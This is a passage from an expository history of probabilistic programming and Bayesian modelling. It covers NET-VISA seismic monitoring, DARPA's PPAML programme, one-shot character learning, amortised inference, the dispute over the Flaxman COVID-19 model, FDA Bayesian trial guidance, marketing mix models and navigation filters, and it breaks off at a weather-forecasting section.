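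According to CTBTO, the member states' working group on verification accepted this version in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts. The software that CTBTO gives to national data centres also includes a NET-VISA module (Keda, Graham and Villagrán, 2025, *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future*). People still do much of the work. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana, 2025) found that scanning for events missing from the older program's list still made the final bulletins significantly more complete.

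### Raw signals and neural networks

NET-VISA works only from detections that simpler software has extracted from the raw signal. *SIG-VISA* describes a system from the same project that models the recorded waves themselves. This can reveal weak events, because two explosions or earthquakes in nearly the same place produce similar waveforms. It also makes inference much harder, since the model has to account for the shape of every wave as well as its arrival. The system uses a form of MCMC that can add and remove events as it runs. The operators described SIG-VISA in 2020 as promising but still at the research stage, and CTBTO's account of its software work in 2025 does not mention it.

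Neural networks have made more progress with raw signals. PhaseNet and EQTransformer are "phase pickers", which read a waveform and mark when each type of wave arrives. *Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations* reports that a modified PhaseNet outperformed the best existing networks on records from northern Europe, in a study of about 151,000 waveforms. Researchers have also trained pickers for the treaty network. *Monitoring System 3-Component Seismic Signal Detection Using the PhaseNet Deep Learning Model* (2023) describes training on 14 years of signals that analysts had linked to events. Steinberg and Gaebler (2025), in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, retrained both PhaseNet and EQTransformer on the network's data.

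These networks are alternatives to the software that supplies NET-VISA's detections, not to NET-VISA itself. NET-VISA could use detections from a better picker once engineers had refitted the model's detection and false-alarm rates. The combined system would resemble the hybrid speech recognisers of the early 2010s.

End-to-end networks later replaced those hybrids, and one could similarly replace NET-VISA. Neural networks that group detections into events already exist, but no published test appears to compare one with NET-VISA on the treaty network. NET-VISA's measured success is against an older, hand-tuned program. A neural network would have plenty of earthquakes to learn from, since analysts confirmed about 160,000 events in the 1,200 days from January 2018, but very few nuclear tests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature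 in 1996. The neural network would also have no location score to look up, so its developers would need another way to find out how much a location's having little seismic activity counted against an explosion there.

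## The push for general-purpose languages, 2013 to 2021

Arora and colleagues wrote NET-VISA's search by hand, and it works only for locating seismic and similar events. In March 2013 DARPA started Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), a programme that aimed to make such hand-coding unnecessary. According to *DARPA envisions the future of machine learning* (2013), each new application took "a Herculean effort", and even specialist teams made slow progress because they lacked tools.

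### What DARPA wanted and what it got

DARPA listed five objectives for the programme: shorter model code that is easier to understand; quicker and cheaper development; less need for expertise among users; models that include more knowledge of their subject and keep queries separate from the code; and models that combine many subjects and kinds of tool. None had a numerical target, which makes it hard to judge how far the programme succeeded.

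The programme ran for about four years and funded several competing languages. Charles River Analytics, which developed the language Figaro, received a contract worth over $5.7 million. Stanford University developed WebPPL, which runs in JavaScript. The teams also had shared challenge problems, apparently at least five, since probcomp's *ppaml-cp5* is a repository for the fifth. One problem was a filtering task involving a drone, the kind of task for which engineers use Kalman and particle filters.

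Stanford's final report, *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Goodman, 2019), describes progress in making inference faster. A simple MCMC engine reruns the whole program every time it proposes a change to one random choice. Goodman's group made WebPPL store the results of earlier function calls so it could rerun only the affected parts. This made each proposal 20 to 100 times faster on several common models. The group also ran small models on a graphics processor at about a billion samples per second, but only in a language that lacked many features of a full probabilistic language.

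The Stanford team produced one of the most practical results in the report, though it had little to do with readable models. The team used MCMC to search for faster versions of short pieces of machine code. It sped up 13 text-handling functions in Google Native Client, a security system in the Chrome browser, by an average of 25% and proved the new versions correct.

Goodman lists software releases, publications and teaching materials, and predicts "high-value applications across diverse sectors" in the near future, but names no working system that depended on WebPPL. People most often used it for data analysis and for modeling human thought. PPAML also had indirect benefits. Three of the people who wrote the textbook by van de Meent and colleagues had PPAML support while at Oxford, and Stanford's work led to Pyro, discussed below.

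No later retrospective appears to credit PPAML with a deployed system. The closest claim is from Charles River Analytics, which stated that Figaro "has been applied successfully to solve a diverse range of" US Department of Defense problems. The company did not identify the problems, and it was selling Figaro's successor, Scruff, at the time. It also lists a supply-chain product based on probabilistic programming, without saying who uses it. As of December 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, showed no updates to Figaro's public code since June 2022.

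Charles River Analytics' own marketing suggests that the objective of reducing the expertise required was only partly met. The company writes that many developers can write good probabilistic programs with little training, but that making inference tractable takes much more expertise. Years after DARPA paid it to work on the problem, the company calls fast, accurate and automatic inference for a wide range of models a "holy grail".

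Some researchers had already stopped expecting one inference engine to handle every model. *Venture* (Mansinghka, Selsam and Perov, 2014) presented a general-purpose language in which users could assemble their own inference strategy from standard parts. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Inference* (Mansinghka, Schaechtle and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach and argued against "rigid black-box inference algorithms". This approach makes specialised inference much easier to write, but someone still has to know which strategy suits the model.

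### Learning a character from one example

The best-known explicit model of this period learned to recognise and draw handwritten characters. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published it in 2015 under the name Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), together with Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. BPL treats each character as a small program for moving a pen. In outline:

```
n = sample(number_of_strokes)
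for i in 1..n:
    stroke[i] = sample(pen_movements)
    start[i] = sample(position relative to earlier strokes)
drawing = sample(the same strokes with natural variation)
observe(image, ink(drawing))
```

The first four lines define the character, and the last two produce one person's drawing of it. Given a single image, BPL searches for strokes that could have produced it. It can then draw the character again by keeping the strokes and rerunning the fifth line. To decide whether another image shows the same character, it calculates the probability that redrawing those strokes would produce that image. Like NET-VISA's search, BPL's was built for a single model.

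In the main test, the system sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Beforehand, it can learn from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compare BPL with the neural networks that other researchers had tried in the meantime:

| Error rate | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters |
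|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% or less | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | |
| Simple image network | 13.5% | 23.2% | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | |
| Siamese network | | | 8.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% |

For the last column, researchers rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters, which gave the networks four times as many characters to learn from. The last two networks also trained on stretched and distorted images.

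BPL's advantage was greatest with the least training data. When trained on five alphabets instead of 30, its error rate rose by less than one percentage point, while the prototypical network's more than doubled. But BPL also had information that the networks lacked. Its training data included recordings of how people moved the pen, and Lake and colleagues had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. They regard this as fair because people don't learn new alphabets from scratch either. Still, the differences in the table reflect prior knowledge as well as method.

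BPL could also draw and invent characters, which a classifier can't. Judges who had to tell its new drawings of a character from human ones were right 52% of the time on average, and only three of the 48 judges were reliably better than chance. Judges were right 49% of the time about characters it had invented to fit an unfamiliar alphabet. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that the people who made the human drawings had been told to copy an example as accurately as they could. The test therefore shows that BPL can imitate careful copying, but not that it varies a character as freely as people might.

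Neural networks now make very few errors on the version of the task that most researchers use, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets and are easier to tell apart. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites 20-character accuracies of 97.6% for a network from 2018 and 98.7% for one from 2022, but does not specify which version of the task was used. On the original task without extra training characters, BPL kept its lead for years. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credits it with the best earlier result.

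*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a system that uses no other alphabets. Judges could hardly tell its drawings from human ones, but the paper describes its classification as "good (albeit not excellent)". Lake himself worked with Feinman on a version of BPL that included neural networks, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts.

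Nobody appears to have used BPL in a product. Companies that need to read handwriting can usually collect far more than one example of each letter, so, as in speech recognition, they have less need for built-in structure.

### Training a network to do the inference

*Automating Inference, Learning, and Design using Probabilistic Programming* (Rainforth, 2017) describes the field's long-term aim as making simulations as easy to invert as they are to run. By 2017, many researchers thought neural networks were the way to achieve this.

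According to Goodman, the Stanford group turned to variational inference because sampling was too slow for large data sets. Variational inference needs gradients and a lot of arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Deep learning libraries handled this much better than JavaScript, so the group joined Uber AI Labs to build Pyro on one of them, PyTorch. Columbia University's Edward and Google's TensorFlow Probability used another library, TensorFlow, in the same way. This approach became known as deep probabilistic programming.

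In these languages, a neural network can be part of the model, as in a variational autoencoder, or it can perform amortised inference without making the model harder to read.

The two-alarm program with the power glitch shows how amortised inference works. A computer runs the program a million times and records which alarms rang and whether there was a fault. Both alarms ring in about 30,364 runs, of which about 8,138 have a fault. A network trained on these runs to predict the fault from the alarms does best if it outputs 8,138 / 30,364, or about 0.27, for a double alarm, which is the correct posterior. The program supplies the labelled examples, so nobody has to inspect a real machine.

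In general, the computer draws many pairs of hidden causes x and data y from the program. It then adjusts the network's distribution q(x | y) to minimise

loss = −average of log q(x | y) over the simulated pairs

Apart from a constant, this loss is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's approximation, averaged over the data that the program generates. Training therefore reduces the divergence that makes importance sampling need so many samples. If training reduced the divergence in the earlier hundred-dimensional example from 50 nats to 2, about seven samples would be enough.

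The network's answers can also serve as guesses for importance sampling, which corrects some of its mistakes. Each guess gets the weight

w = p(x) p(y | x) / q(x | y)

Suppose a badly trained network gives a fault a probability of 0.5 when both alarms ring. Half its guesses will be faults, each with a weight of 0.008138 / 0.5 = 0.0163, and half will be no fault, each with a weight of 0.022226 / 0.5 = 0.0445. Faults then carry 27% of the total weight, which is the right answer. The correction can't help if the network's guesses almost never include the truth, and the computer must be able to calculate the program's probabilities.

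Wood, Teng and Zinkov (2019), in *HASTY*, summarise a system that turns a probabilistic program into a trained network. The system made inference significantly faster in several tests, including one on Captchas. Pyro more often trains its network on the real data by variational inference, so it can learn unknown parts of the model at the same time. However, when a posterior has several separate peaks, the resulting approximation tends to cover only one of them.

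Amortised inference is worthwhile when people run many queries on the same model. If MCMC takes a minute per query and training the network takes a week, the network saves time only after about 10,000 queries. Any change to the model also requires simulating new examples and retraining the network, which could be a serious obstacle if people revise the model every day.

DARPA funded an attempt to put this method into ordinary use, under a later programme to automate machine learning for government staff without technical training. Frank Wood's group, at Oxford and later at the University of British Columbia, was to build a compiler called Hasty. Other teams would write short probabilistic programs, and Hasty would turn each one into a fast network for their library of tools.

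In *HASTY*, Wood (2021) gives the example of telephone numbers, which people write in many formats. A program picks a country code, an area code and a number, then writes them in one of the usual formats with occasional errors. The trained network reads a string such as "(212)646-7177" and identifies each part. Wood concedes that a carefully written search pattern could probably do this too, but expects it to break more easily when the errors change.

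The Oxford contract ended in January 2019 without a first version of Hasty. The group later produced two compilers, Daphne and PyProb, and used them to build tools for telephone numbers, names and dates. But the other teams never used the compilers to make their own tools, an opportunity that Wood calls "untapped". Wood blames how the programme was organised and believes many more tools would have followed if it had lasted longer. The other teams could instead choose from existing libraries of machine learning methods, without writing a generative model.

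### Two supercomputer demonstrations

Celeste, a project by Regier and colleagues, showed that inference in explicit models could make use of very large computers. It models how stars and galaxies produce the pixels in telescope images. Running on 8,192 nodes of the Cori supercomputer in California, it processed 178 terabytes of data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey in 14.6 minutes and estimated the properties of 188 million stars and galaxies. It also measured the uncertainty of its estimates for each object, which ordinary catalogues do less systematically.

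Like NET-VISA, Celeste relied on hand-coded inference. Its developers wrote a variational method in Julia, a general scientific language. Celeste did not replace the survey's own cataloguing software. Regier's group later trained neural networks on simulated images so that they would not have to repeat the heavy computation for each new set of images.

Etalumis was a much better test of general-purpose inference. Physicists had written Sherpa, a large C++ program that simulates particle collisions, and nobody wanted to rewrite it in a probabilistic language. Baydin and colleagues connected Sherpa to PyProb, which took control of each random choice as Sherpa ran. PyProb could then record the choices, calculate their probabilities and train a network to propose choices that would explain a given detector reading. Training used 1,024 nodes of the Cori supercomputer, with 32 processor cores each.

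The team tested the method on simulated decays of the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, and checked the network's results against a long MCMC run. The method produced a posterior over the events inside the simulator, which a physicist could inspect step by step. Because the test used simulated data, it did not show that the method works despite the differences between Sherpa and a real detector. Particle physicists do not appear to have adopted Etalumis for routine analysis.

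### How much the choice of engine matters

Facebook's probabilistic programming team released a set of standard tests in 2020. Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *PPL Bench*, timed Facebook's own language, Bean Machine, against Stan, PyMC3 and JAGS, an older language in the style of BUGS. Nimar Arora, who had developed NET-VISA, was one of the authors. Running times in seconds were:

| Model | Stan | PyMC3 | JAGS | Bean Machine |
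|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20,000 data points | 47 | 48 | 491 | 299 |
| Logistic regression, 200,000 data points | 10,119 | | | 1,167 |
| Regression that tolerates outliers, 20,000 data points | 35 | 46 | 742 | 147 |
| Regression that tolerates outliers, 200,000 data points | 141 | | | 250 |
| Topics in documents, 3,000 words and 100 topics | 439 | 299 | 0.7 | |

JAGS was at least ten times slower than Stan on the smaller regressions and more than 600 times faster on the topic model. The topic model consists of yes-or-no variables, which Stan can't sample, so Kulkarni and colleagues replaced each one with a pair of continuous variables. They suspect that this slowed Stan down. They also note that JAGS is written in C++, but Stan compiles its models to C++ too, so the replacement of the variables is the more likely explanation.

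Running time alone can be misleading, because successive MCMC samples resemble one another. On the larger logistic regression, Bean Machine ran almost nine times as fast as Stan. But for a typical quantity in the model, it took about four minutes to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, while Stan took about 17 seconds. On the larger outlier-tolerant regression, Stan finished first, but Bean Machine produced the equivalent of independent samples more than twice as fast.

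Changing the algorithm within one language can matter as much as changing the language. Stan's MCMC took 485 seconds to estimate the right labels for 10,000 items from the judgements of 100 unreliable people. Its simplest form of variational inference took 15 seconds and predicted new data equally well. A more flexible form took 36 seconds and gave slightly different predictions, although in theory it should get closer to the posterior. A user who wanted automatic inference would have had no obvious way to know these results in advance.

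These tests somewhat favour probabilistic languages. Kulkarni and colleagues generated the data from the same models that the engines then fitted, so the models could not be misspecified, and they did not include a neural network for comparison. But their employer's language often lost in the results they published, which makes the timings more believable.

### Company languages after the research teams left

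Facebook had already tried to bring probabilistic programming to its ordinary software engineers. Its earlier language, *HackPPL* (2019), extended Hack, the language in which the company writes much of its website. The HackPPL team reported trying it on one "representative problem faced by social media companies", which does not show that Facebook relied on it. Tolpin had similarly added probabilistic programming to Go with Infergo, reasoning that engineers would rather use a new feature of a familiar language than learn a separate one.

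There is better evidence that the team's later work was used. Meta, formerly Facebook, laid off the whole team in November 2022. Eric Lippert, who co-wrote PPL Bench, wrote afterwards that the team had regularly put models into production, and that these saved the company millions of dollars a year more than they cost. This is a former employee's account, and Meta has not published its own figures.

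Uber closed its AI lab in 2020, less than three years after releasing Pyro. Pyro had attracted outside contributors by then, and several of its main developers moved to the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts. There they used it to estimate from millions of coronavirus genomes which mutations helped the virus spread. That analysis is better documented than any known use of Pyro in Uber's own business.

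## Where hand-written Bayesian models are standard practice, 2012 to 2026

While the technology companies were closing their research teams, probabilistic languages were becoming ordinary tools in epidemiology and marketing, and drug regulators were growing more willing to accept Bayesian analyses. Navigation engineers had relied on explicit models since the 1960s. Most of these users want to know what caused something or how uncertain an estimate is, which they can't learn from accurate predictions alone.

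### What Stan, PyMC and NumPyro automate

A group at Columbia University first released Stan, which has its own modeling language, in 2012. PyMC works inside Python, as does NumPyro, a relative of Pyro built on Google's numerical library JAX. In all three, the user writes a prior and a likelihood. The software then derives the gradient and runs the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that stops each trajectory when it starts to double back. The software also tunes the step size during a warm-up period.

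The software usually runs several chains from different starting points and reports R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value well above 1 means that the chains have not converged on the same distribution and the results are unreliable. A value near 1 is evidence of convergence but not proof, since all the chains may have missed the same peak in the distribution. An epidemiologist can add a term to a model and rerun it without writing inference code, but still has to decide whether the term belongs in the model.

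### Partial pooling

Suppose researchers try a treatment at several sites. One site reports an effect of 28 with a standard error of 15. The average effect across all sites is 8, and the true effects vary between sites with a standard deviation of 6. In the generic language of the alarm example:

```
effect = sample(Normal(8, 6))
observe(28, Normal(effect, 15))
```

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the site's own result and the overall mean:

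weight on the site's result = 6² / (6² + 15²) = 0.138

estimate = 0.138 × 28 + 0.862 × 8 = 10.8

The site's estimate shrinks most of the way towards the average because its measurement was noisy. If the standard error were 3, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 24. Pooling also narrows the site's 95% interval, which runs from about −1 to 57 on its own data and from about 0 to 22 after pooling.

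Statisticians call this partial pooling. Complete pooling would treat all the sites as identical and give 8, and no pooling would give 28. In practice nobody knows the 8 and the 6 beforehand, so the program infers them from all the sites. Such a model is called hierarchical, and the languages above make it easy to write. But the model assumes the sites differ only by chance variation around a common mean. If this site had used a stronger dose, pooling would hide a real difference.

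### Epidemic models

Health agencies rarely see infections directly, so they have to infer whether an epidemic is growing from deaths, hospital admissions and positive tests, which arrive late and miss many cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated this for individual states with EpiNow2, a package that runs on Stan. Its forecasting centre also developed PyRenew, a toolkit built on NumPyro for combining data such as hospital admissions and virus levels in sewage. Language models have since begun to write epidemic forecasting programs too.

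The best-known model of this kind appeared in *Nature* in 2020. Flaxman and colleagues, a group based at Imperial College London, estimated how much five government measures had slowed the coronavirus in 11 European countries up to early May. The measures were advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and full lockdowns. The program, written in Stan, works roughly like this:

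```
for each country:
    R0 = sample(initial reproduction number)
    for each day:
        R = R0 * product(1 - effect[m] for each measure m in force)
        infections = R * weighted average of recent infections
        expected = fatality_rate * earlier infections, spread over the delay
        observe(deaths, distribution around expected)
```

R is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1.

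*The coronavirus response* quotes the two findings that attracted the most attention: the measures together had averted about 3.1 million deaths, and lockdown had reduced transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%). It adds that the Belgian state used the article to defend its policy in a legal case.

### The dispute over Sweden

Sweden never locked down, yet its deaths indicated that R had fallen below 1 there too. A model in which each measure has the same effect everywhere cannot easily account for this. The published program therefore added a term to the preprint's model that let the last measure in each country work better or worse there than elsewhere. The last measure was a ban on public events in Sweden and lockdown in the other ten countries.

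Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and examined the effect of this term. The program estimated that banning public events had reduced transmission by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries. It seemed unlikely that such bans would work only in the one country that had no lockdown. Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the program attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to whichever measure came last.

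They tested this by changing the Swedish dates. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and different versions of the program had used each date. With the later date, the events ban came last and received most of the credit. With the earlier date, the school closures of 18 March did. Sweden had moved only high schools and universities online, so it could also be counted as never having closed its schools. In that case, the credit moved again to whichever measure was then last.

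Soltesz and colleagues concluded that the data could not separate the effects of individual measures, including lockdown, because governments had introduced them within days of one another and deaths follow infections after a long, variable delay. They attributed the narrow intervals to the model's structure and described the error as "mistaking assumptions for conclusions". They did not dispute that the measures as a whole had slowed the virus.

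Flaxman and colleagues replied in the same issue. They accepted that they could have stated more openly how large a special term Sweden needed, and that their data did not capture the voluntary distancing Sweden had relied on. But they wanted to know what worked in most countries, so they argued that a good model should give similar answers when any one country is left out. The version that assumed each measure had the same effect in every country failed this test, because its estimates changed markedly when Sweden was left out. The published model passed, as did a new one that partially pooled every measure across countries. The posterior probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% with identical effects, 96% when they averaged separate analyses of each country, and 100% in the published and partially pooled models.

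They also simulated epidemics with the real dates. In each set of 20 simulations, one measure reduced transmission by about 59% and the others by about 5%. The strong measure was lockdown, school closures and self-isolation in turn, and the program identified it correctly each time. This is good evidence that the dates alone did not cause the program to attribute the effect to lockdown.

The simulations also included a change in behaviour that the program did not model, but its timing was random. Real people probably became more cautious as the news got worse, which was also when governments imposed lockdowns. A program in which R changes only when a government acts has to attribute the effect of that caution to one of the measures. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that their simulations could not rule out other explanations. The 76% and the 100% are both probabilities under models that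 share this assumption about R, much as 0.77 was the correct answer for a machine whose alarms had separate power supplies.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, made a different objection, that the reproduction number falls even without interventions as fewer people remain susceptible. This effect matters less for spring 2020, when only a small share of people in most of these countries had been infected.

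Outsiders could find the questionable term, remove it and see what changed, because it was in public code. They also noticed that the code and one of the article's figures used different dates for self-isolation in Spain. Critics of a neural network could also have retrained it without Sweden, but they would have found no term in it for Sweden's last measure. Still, the model misled people even though it was readable. *Nature* received the criticism in June 2020 and published it on 23 December. The article had been accessed 250,000 times by June, and several countries had locked down again by the time the exchange appeared.

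Later researchers mostly kept the hierarchical approach and used more data. *Using a Bayesian hierarchical approach to study the association between non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Khazaei, Küchenhoff and colleagues, 2023) combined data on cases, hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths for 16 German states over 21 months. *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions* used almost three years of data from 38 European countries and found that the effectiveness of government measures varied substantially between countries, which is a reason to doubt any model that assumes identical effects everywhere.

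### Drug trials

Most drug trials use a statistical model, but Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* notes that Bayesian methods have had a limited role in pivotal drug trials. International guidelines have permitted these methods since 1998, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The usual standard is that a trial of a drug with no benefit should have at most a 2.5% chance of concluding that the drug has one.

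In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft, non-binding guidance on these methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It concentrates on trials whose main conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. One example is the final trial of Rebyota, a product for preventing repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. The trial's main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial, and FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. In a diabetes trial of the drug liraglutide, statisticians used partial pooling to estimate the drug's effect in four regions of the world.

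A Bayesian trial typically succeeds if

Pr(effect > a) > c

where a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required posterior probability. The company has to choose and justify both before the trial starts.

Borrowing from earlier trials makes this standard hard to reconcile with the usual one. Suppose an earlier trial measured an effect two standard errors above zero, and a company runs a new trial of the same size. Without borrowing, and with a flat prior, the new result z must exceed 1.96 standard errors for the posterior probability of a benefit to exceed 97.5%. If the analysis counts the earlier trial in full, the condition becomes

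(2 + z) / √2 > 1.96

so z only has to exceed 0.77. A useless drug would achieve this in about 22% of new trials.

FDA's draft says that this rise in the false positive rate is a poor measure of how much an analysis borrows, because the calculation assumes that the drug does nothing while the prior contains evidence that it works. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* distinguishes the conventional rate, which is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, from the Bayesian probability that a positive result is wrong. The Bayesian probability is only as reliable as the prior, so if the earlier trial's result was a fluke, borrowing carries that error into the new trial.

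FDA therefore asks companies to simulate what happens when the new data conflict with the prior, and to report how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors. It also suggests expressing the prior as an equivalent number of patients. If a prior is equivalent to 50 patients and the trial enrols 100, a third of the information comes from the prior. FDA recommends that companies describe the evidence they left out as well as what they used, and that they submit their code, convergence checks and the random seeds for any MCMC so that reviewers can reproduce the results.

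Reviewers of a drug application would thus get, before a decision, much of the information that Soltesz and colleagues had to work out for themselves. This takes time, but little compared with a large trial. It also helps that the models are small. They usually describe how results vary between groups of patients, not how the drug works in the body.

### Marketing measurement

Marketing mix models use a company's total spending and sales to estimate how much each advertising channel, such as television, search engines or social media, adds to its sales. They became more popular as privacy rules and browser restrictions made it harder to track individual customers. Google released its own model, Meridian, to all users in January 2025 (Nair, 2025, *Meridian is now available to everyone*). About 60% of US advertisers use such models, according to a Google figure cited in Neowin's *Google launches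 Meridian open-source marketing mix model for everyone*.

Google's *Model specification* sets out the entire model. In simplified form:

sales(region, week) = trend + regional level + controls + Σ b(region, channel) × Hill(Adstock(spending)) + noise

Adstock is a weighted average of spending in the current and previous weeks, because people may buy something weeks after seeing an advertisement. The Hill function makes returns diminish:

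Hill(q) = 1 / (1 + (q / h)^(−s))

With s = 1, raising q from h to 2h increases the result only from 0.50 to 0.67. Meridian partially pools each channel's effect across regions but assumes that carryover and diminishing returns are the same in every region. It runs the No-U-Turn Sampler, usually on graphics processors.

Google's *General product information* states that Meridian is "designed for causal inference, not prediction" and cannot forecast sales. Unlike forecasts, which can be compared with later sales, its causal estimates are hard to check because nobody observes what a company would have sold without its search advertising.

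A model can predict sales well and still estimate each channel's returns poorly. In *When Predictive Fit Misleads*, Chen and Lim (2026) simulated sales from six channels whose true returns they knew. They compared the model that had generated the data with one that used a slightly different curve for diminishing returns. The second model fitted new sales data marginally better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.99480 against 0.99477, but its average error in estimating returns was 47% larger. When sales were very noisy, the best-fitting model had the most accurate return estimates only about half the time. A neural network that predicted sales even better could also estimate returns poorly.

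Companies also tend to advertise more when they expect high demand, so a model's estimate of the effect of advertising can easily include sales that the demand caused. Niklas Heusch, a researcher at the online retailer Zalando, simulated this situation. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that a conventional model estimated a return of 10.61 on each unit of spending when the true figure was 4.20. Even when Heusch gave the model the true causes of demand, its estimate stayed above 8.

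A more flexible model would not necessarily help. Dew, Padilla and Shchetkina (2024), in *Your MMM is Broken*, show that the data often cannot distinguish diminishing returns from changes in how effective advertising is over time, although the two can call for different budgets. They recommend experiments, as does Heusch. A company can switch off one channel in randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest. Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, writes sales in each group, scaled to the same size, as

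normal regions: everything else + effect of normal spending

switched-off regions: everything else + effect of reduced spending

Subtracting one line from the other removes "everything else", including influences that nobody measured. How quickly the gap between the groups opens and closes shows how long advertising keeps working. Heusch uses these differences to estimate the terms for carryover, diminishing returns and effectiveness, which analysts can then use in the full model.

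Google's Meridian lets analysts use experimental results as priors. Without them, its default prior implies an average return of 1.83 before any data are included. Google sells advertising, so it has a financial interest in that number. Advertisers can read and change the prior, but they need a reason to choose another. Good experiments are expensive, and PPC Land reports that most advertisers run only one or two a year.

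### Navigation and tracking

The Kalman filter uses the same arithmetic as partial pooling. Suppose a drone's navigation system predicts that the drone is 8 metres east of its launch point, with a standard deviation of 6. A satellite receiver puts it at 28 metres, with a standard deviation of 15. The filter's new estimate is 10.8 metres, with a standard deviation of 5.6. If the drone then flies about 5 metres further east, with a standard deviation of 3, the next prediction is 15.8 metres, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The filter repeats these two steps with each new measurement.

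NASA used a Kalman filter to navigate the Apollo spacecraft, and engineers still use filters derived from it in aircraft, satellites and drones. The calculation fits on a very small computer, and most of the model comes from the laws of motion. The filter also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which the system can use to reject a satellite reading that is implausibly far from that prediction.

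A standard Kalman filter revises only its estimate of the present state. Robots that build maps often need to correct their past positions too, so engineers use factor graphs, the same kind of diagram as in TrueSkill. Each past position is an unknown, and each measurement is a factor linking a few of them. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps around a loop, and each step adds an independent error of 0.1 metres in a given direction. By the end, its position in that direction is uncertain by 1 metre. If the robot recognises its starting point, a new factor links the two ends of the path. This removes nearly all the final error and reduces the uncertainty halfway round from 0.71 to 0.5 metres.

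Because each factor involves only a few positions, software such as GTSAM, an open-source library from Georgia Tech, can quickly find the most probable path even when it contains thousands of positions. Like NET-VISA, these systems have specialised inference code. Many also use neural networks to find landmarks in camera images and pass the results to the explicit model, much as the hybrid speech recognisers did.

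### What these areas share

Most of these areas have little data on the question that matters. Flaxman and colleagues had data from 11 countries, and a trial of a drug for a rare disease may have few patients. A navigation system has plenty of measurements, but its designers already know the laws of motion and have little reason to make a network learn them. Learned models can still be competitive where the physics is known, as they now are with physics-based models in weather forecasting.

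The users also need probabilities and causal effects, not just the most likely outcome. A regulator has to know how probable it is that a drug works, and an advertiser has to know the effect of spending more. Neural networks can estimate both, but someone still has to state the assumptions that connect the data to the effect. An explicit model can include those assumptions, and an outside reviewer, such as the FDA or a rival research group, can challenge them one at a time.

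None of this guarantees that the models work well. In a 2026 industry survey reported by PPC Land, up to 75% of advertising buyers thought marketing mix models and related methods were underperforming. A marketing model can be wrong for years if nobody runs an experiment, whereas the next few measurements will usually expose a bad assumption in a navigation filter.

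## Learned models enter forecasting, driving and tabular prediction, 2020 to 2026

Weather forecasters understand the physics of their field about as well as navigation engineers understand theirs, and for decades they based their forecasts on it. Neural networks now outperform physics-based forecasts on most measures, but they still depend on physics for their initial conditions.

A neural network can replace an explicit model, as happened in speech recognition, absorb it by training on data the model generates, or work in combination with it. Weather forecasting and gravitational-wave analysis currently combine the two, while the best-known network for tabular data absorbed its explicit models. Self-driving cars are harder to classify because many of their parts were already neural networks before companies began end-to-end training.

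### How physics-based forecasting works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based system that researchers usually treat as the one to beat. Before it can predict anything, it has to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, a step called data assimilation. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that its method, 4D-Var, combines observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short-range forecast. In simplified form, 4D-Var looks for the state x that minimises

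J(x) = Σ (x − short-range forecast)² / 2σ_f² + Σ (observation − observation predicted from x)² / 2σ_o²

where σ_f and σ_o are the typical errors of the forecast and the observations. If the errors follow bell curves, this is the most probable state under the posterior, with the forecast as the prior. For one temperature and one thermometer, it is the same weighted average that a Kalman filter calculates. But a global state contains tens of millions of numbers, and the observations cover several hours, so the computer has to run the physics forward to work out what each instrument should have recorded. Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

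A simulation then advances the analysis in short steps by approximately solving the equations for air, heat and moisture. Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs a set of 50 simulations, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 produce a storm, the chance of a storm is about 30%.

Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, but no computer can solve them for every cloud on Earth. Weather simulations therefore use simplified formulas for anything smaller than their grid cells, so a neural network could make more accurate forecasts.

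### GenCast and ECMWF's own network

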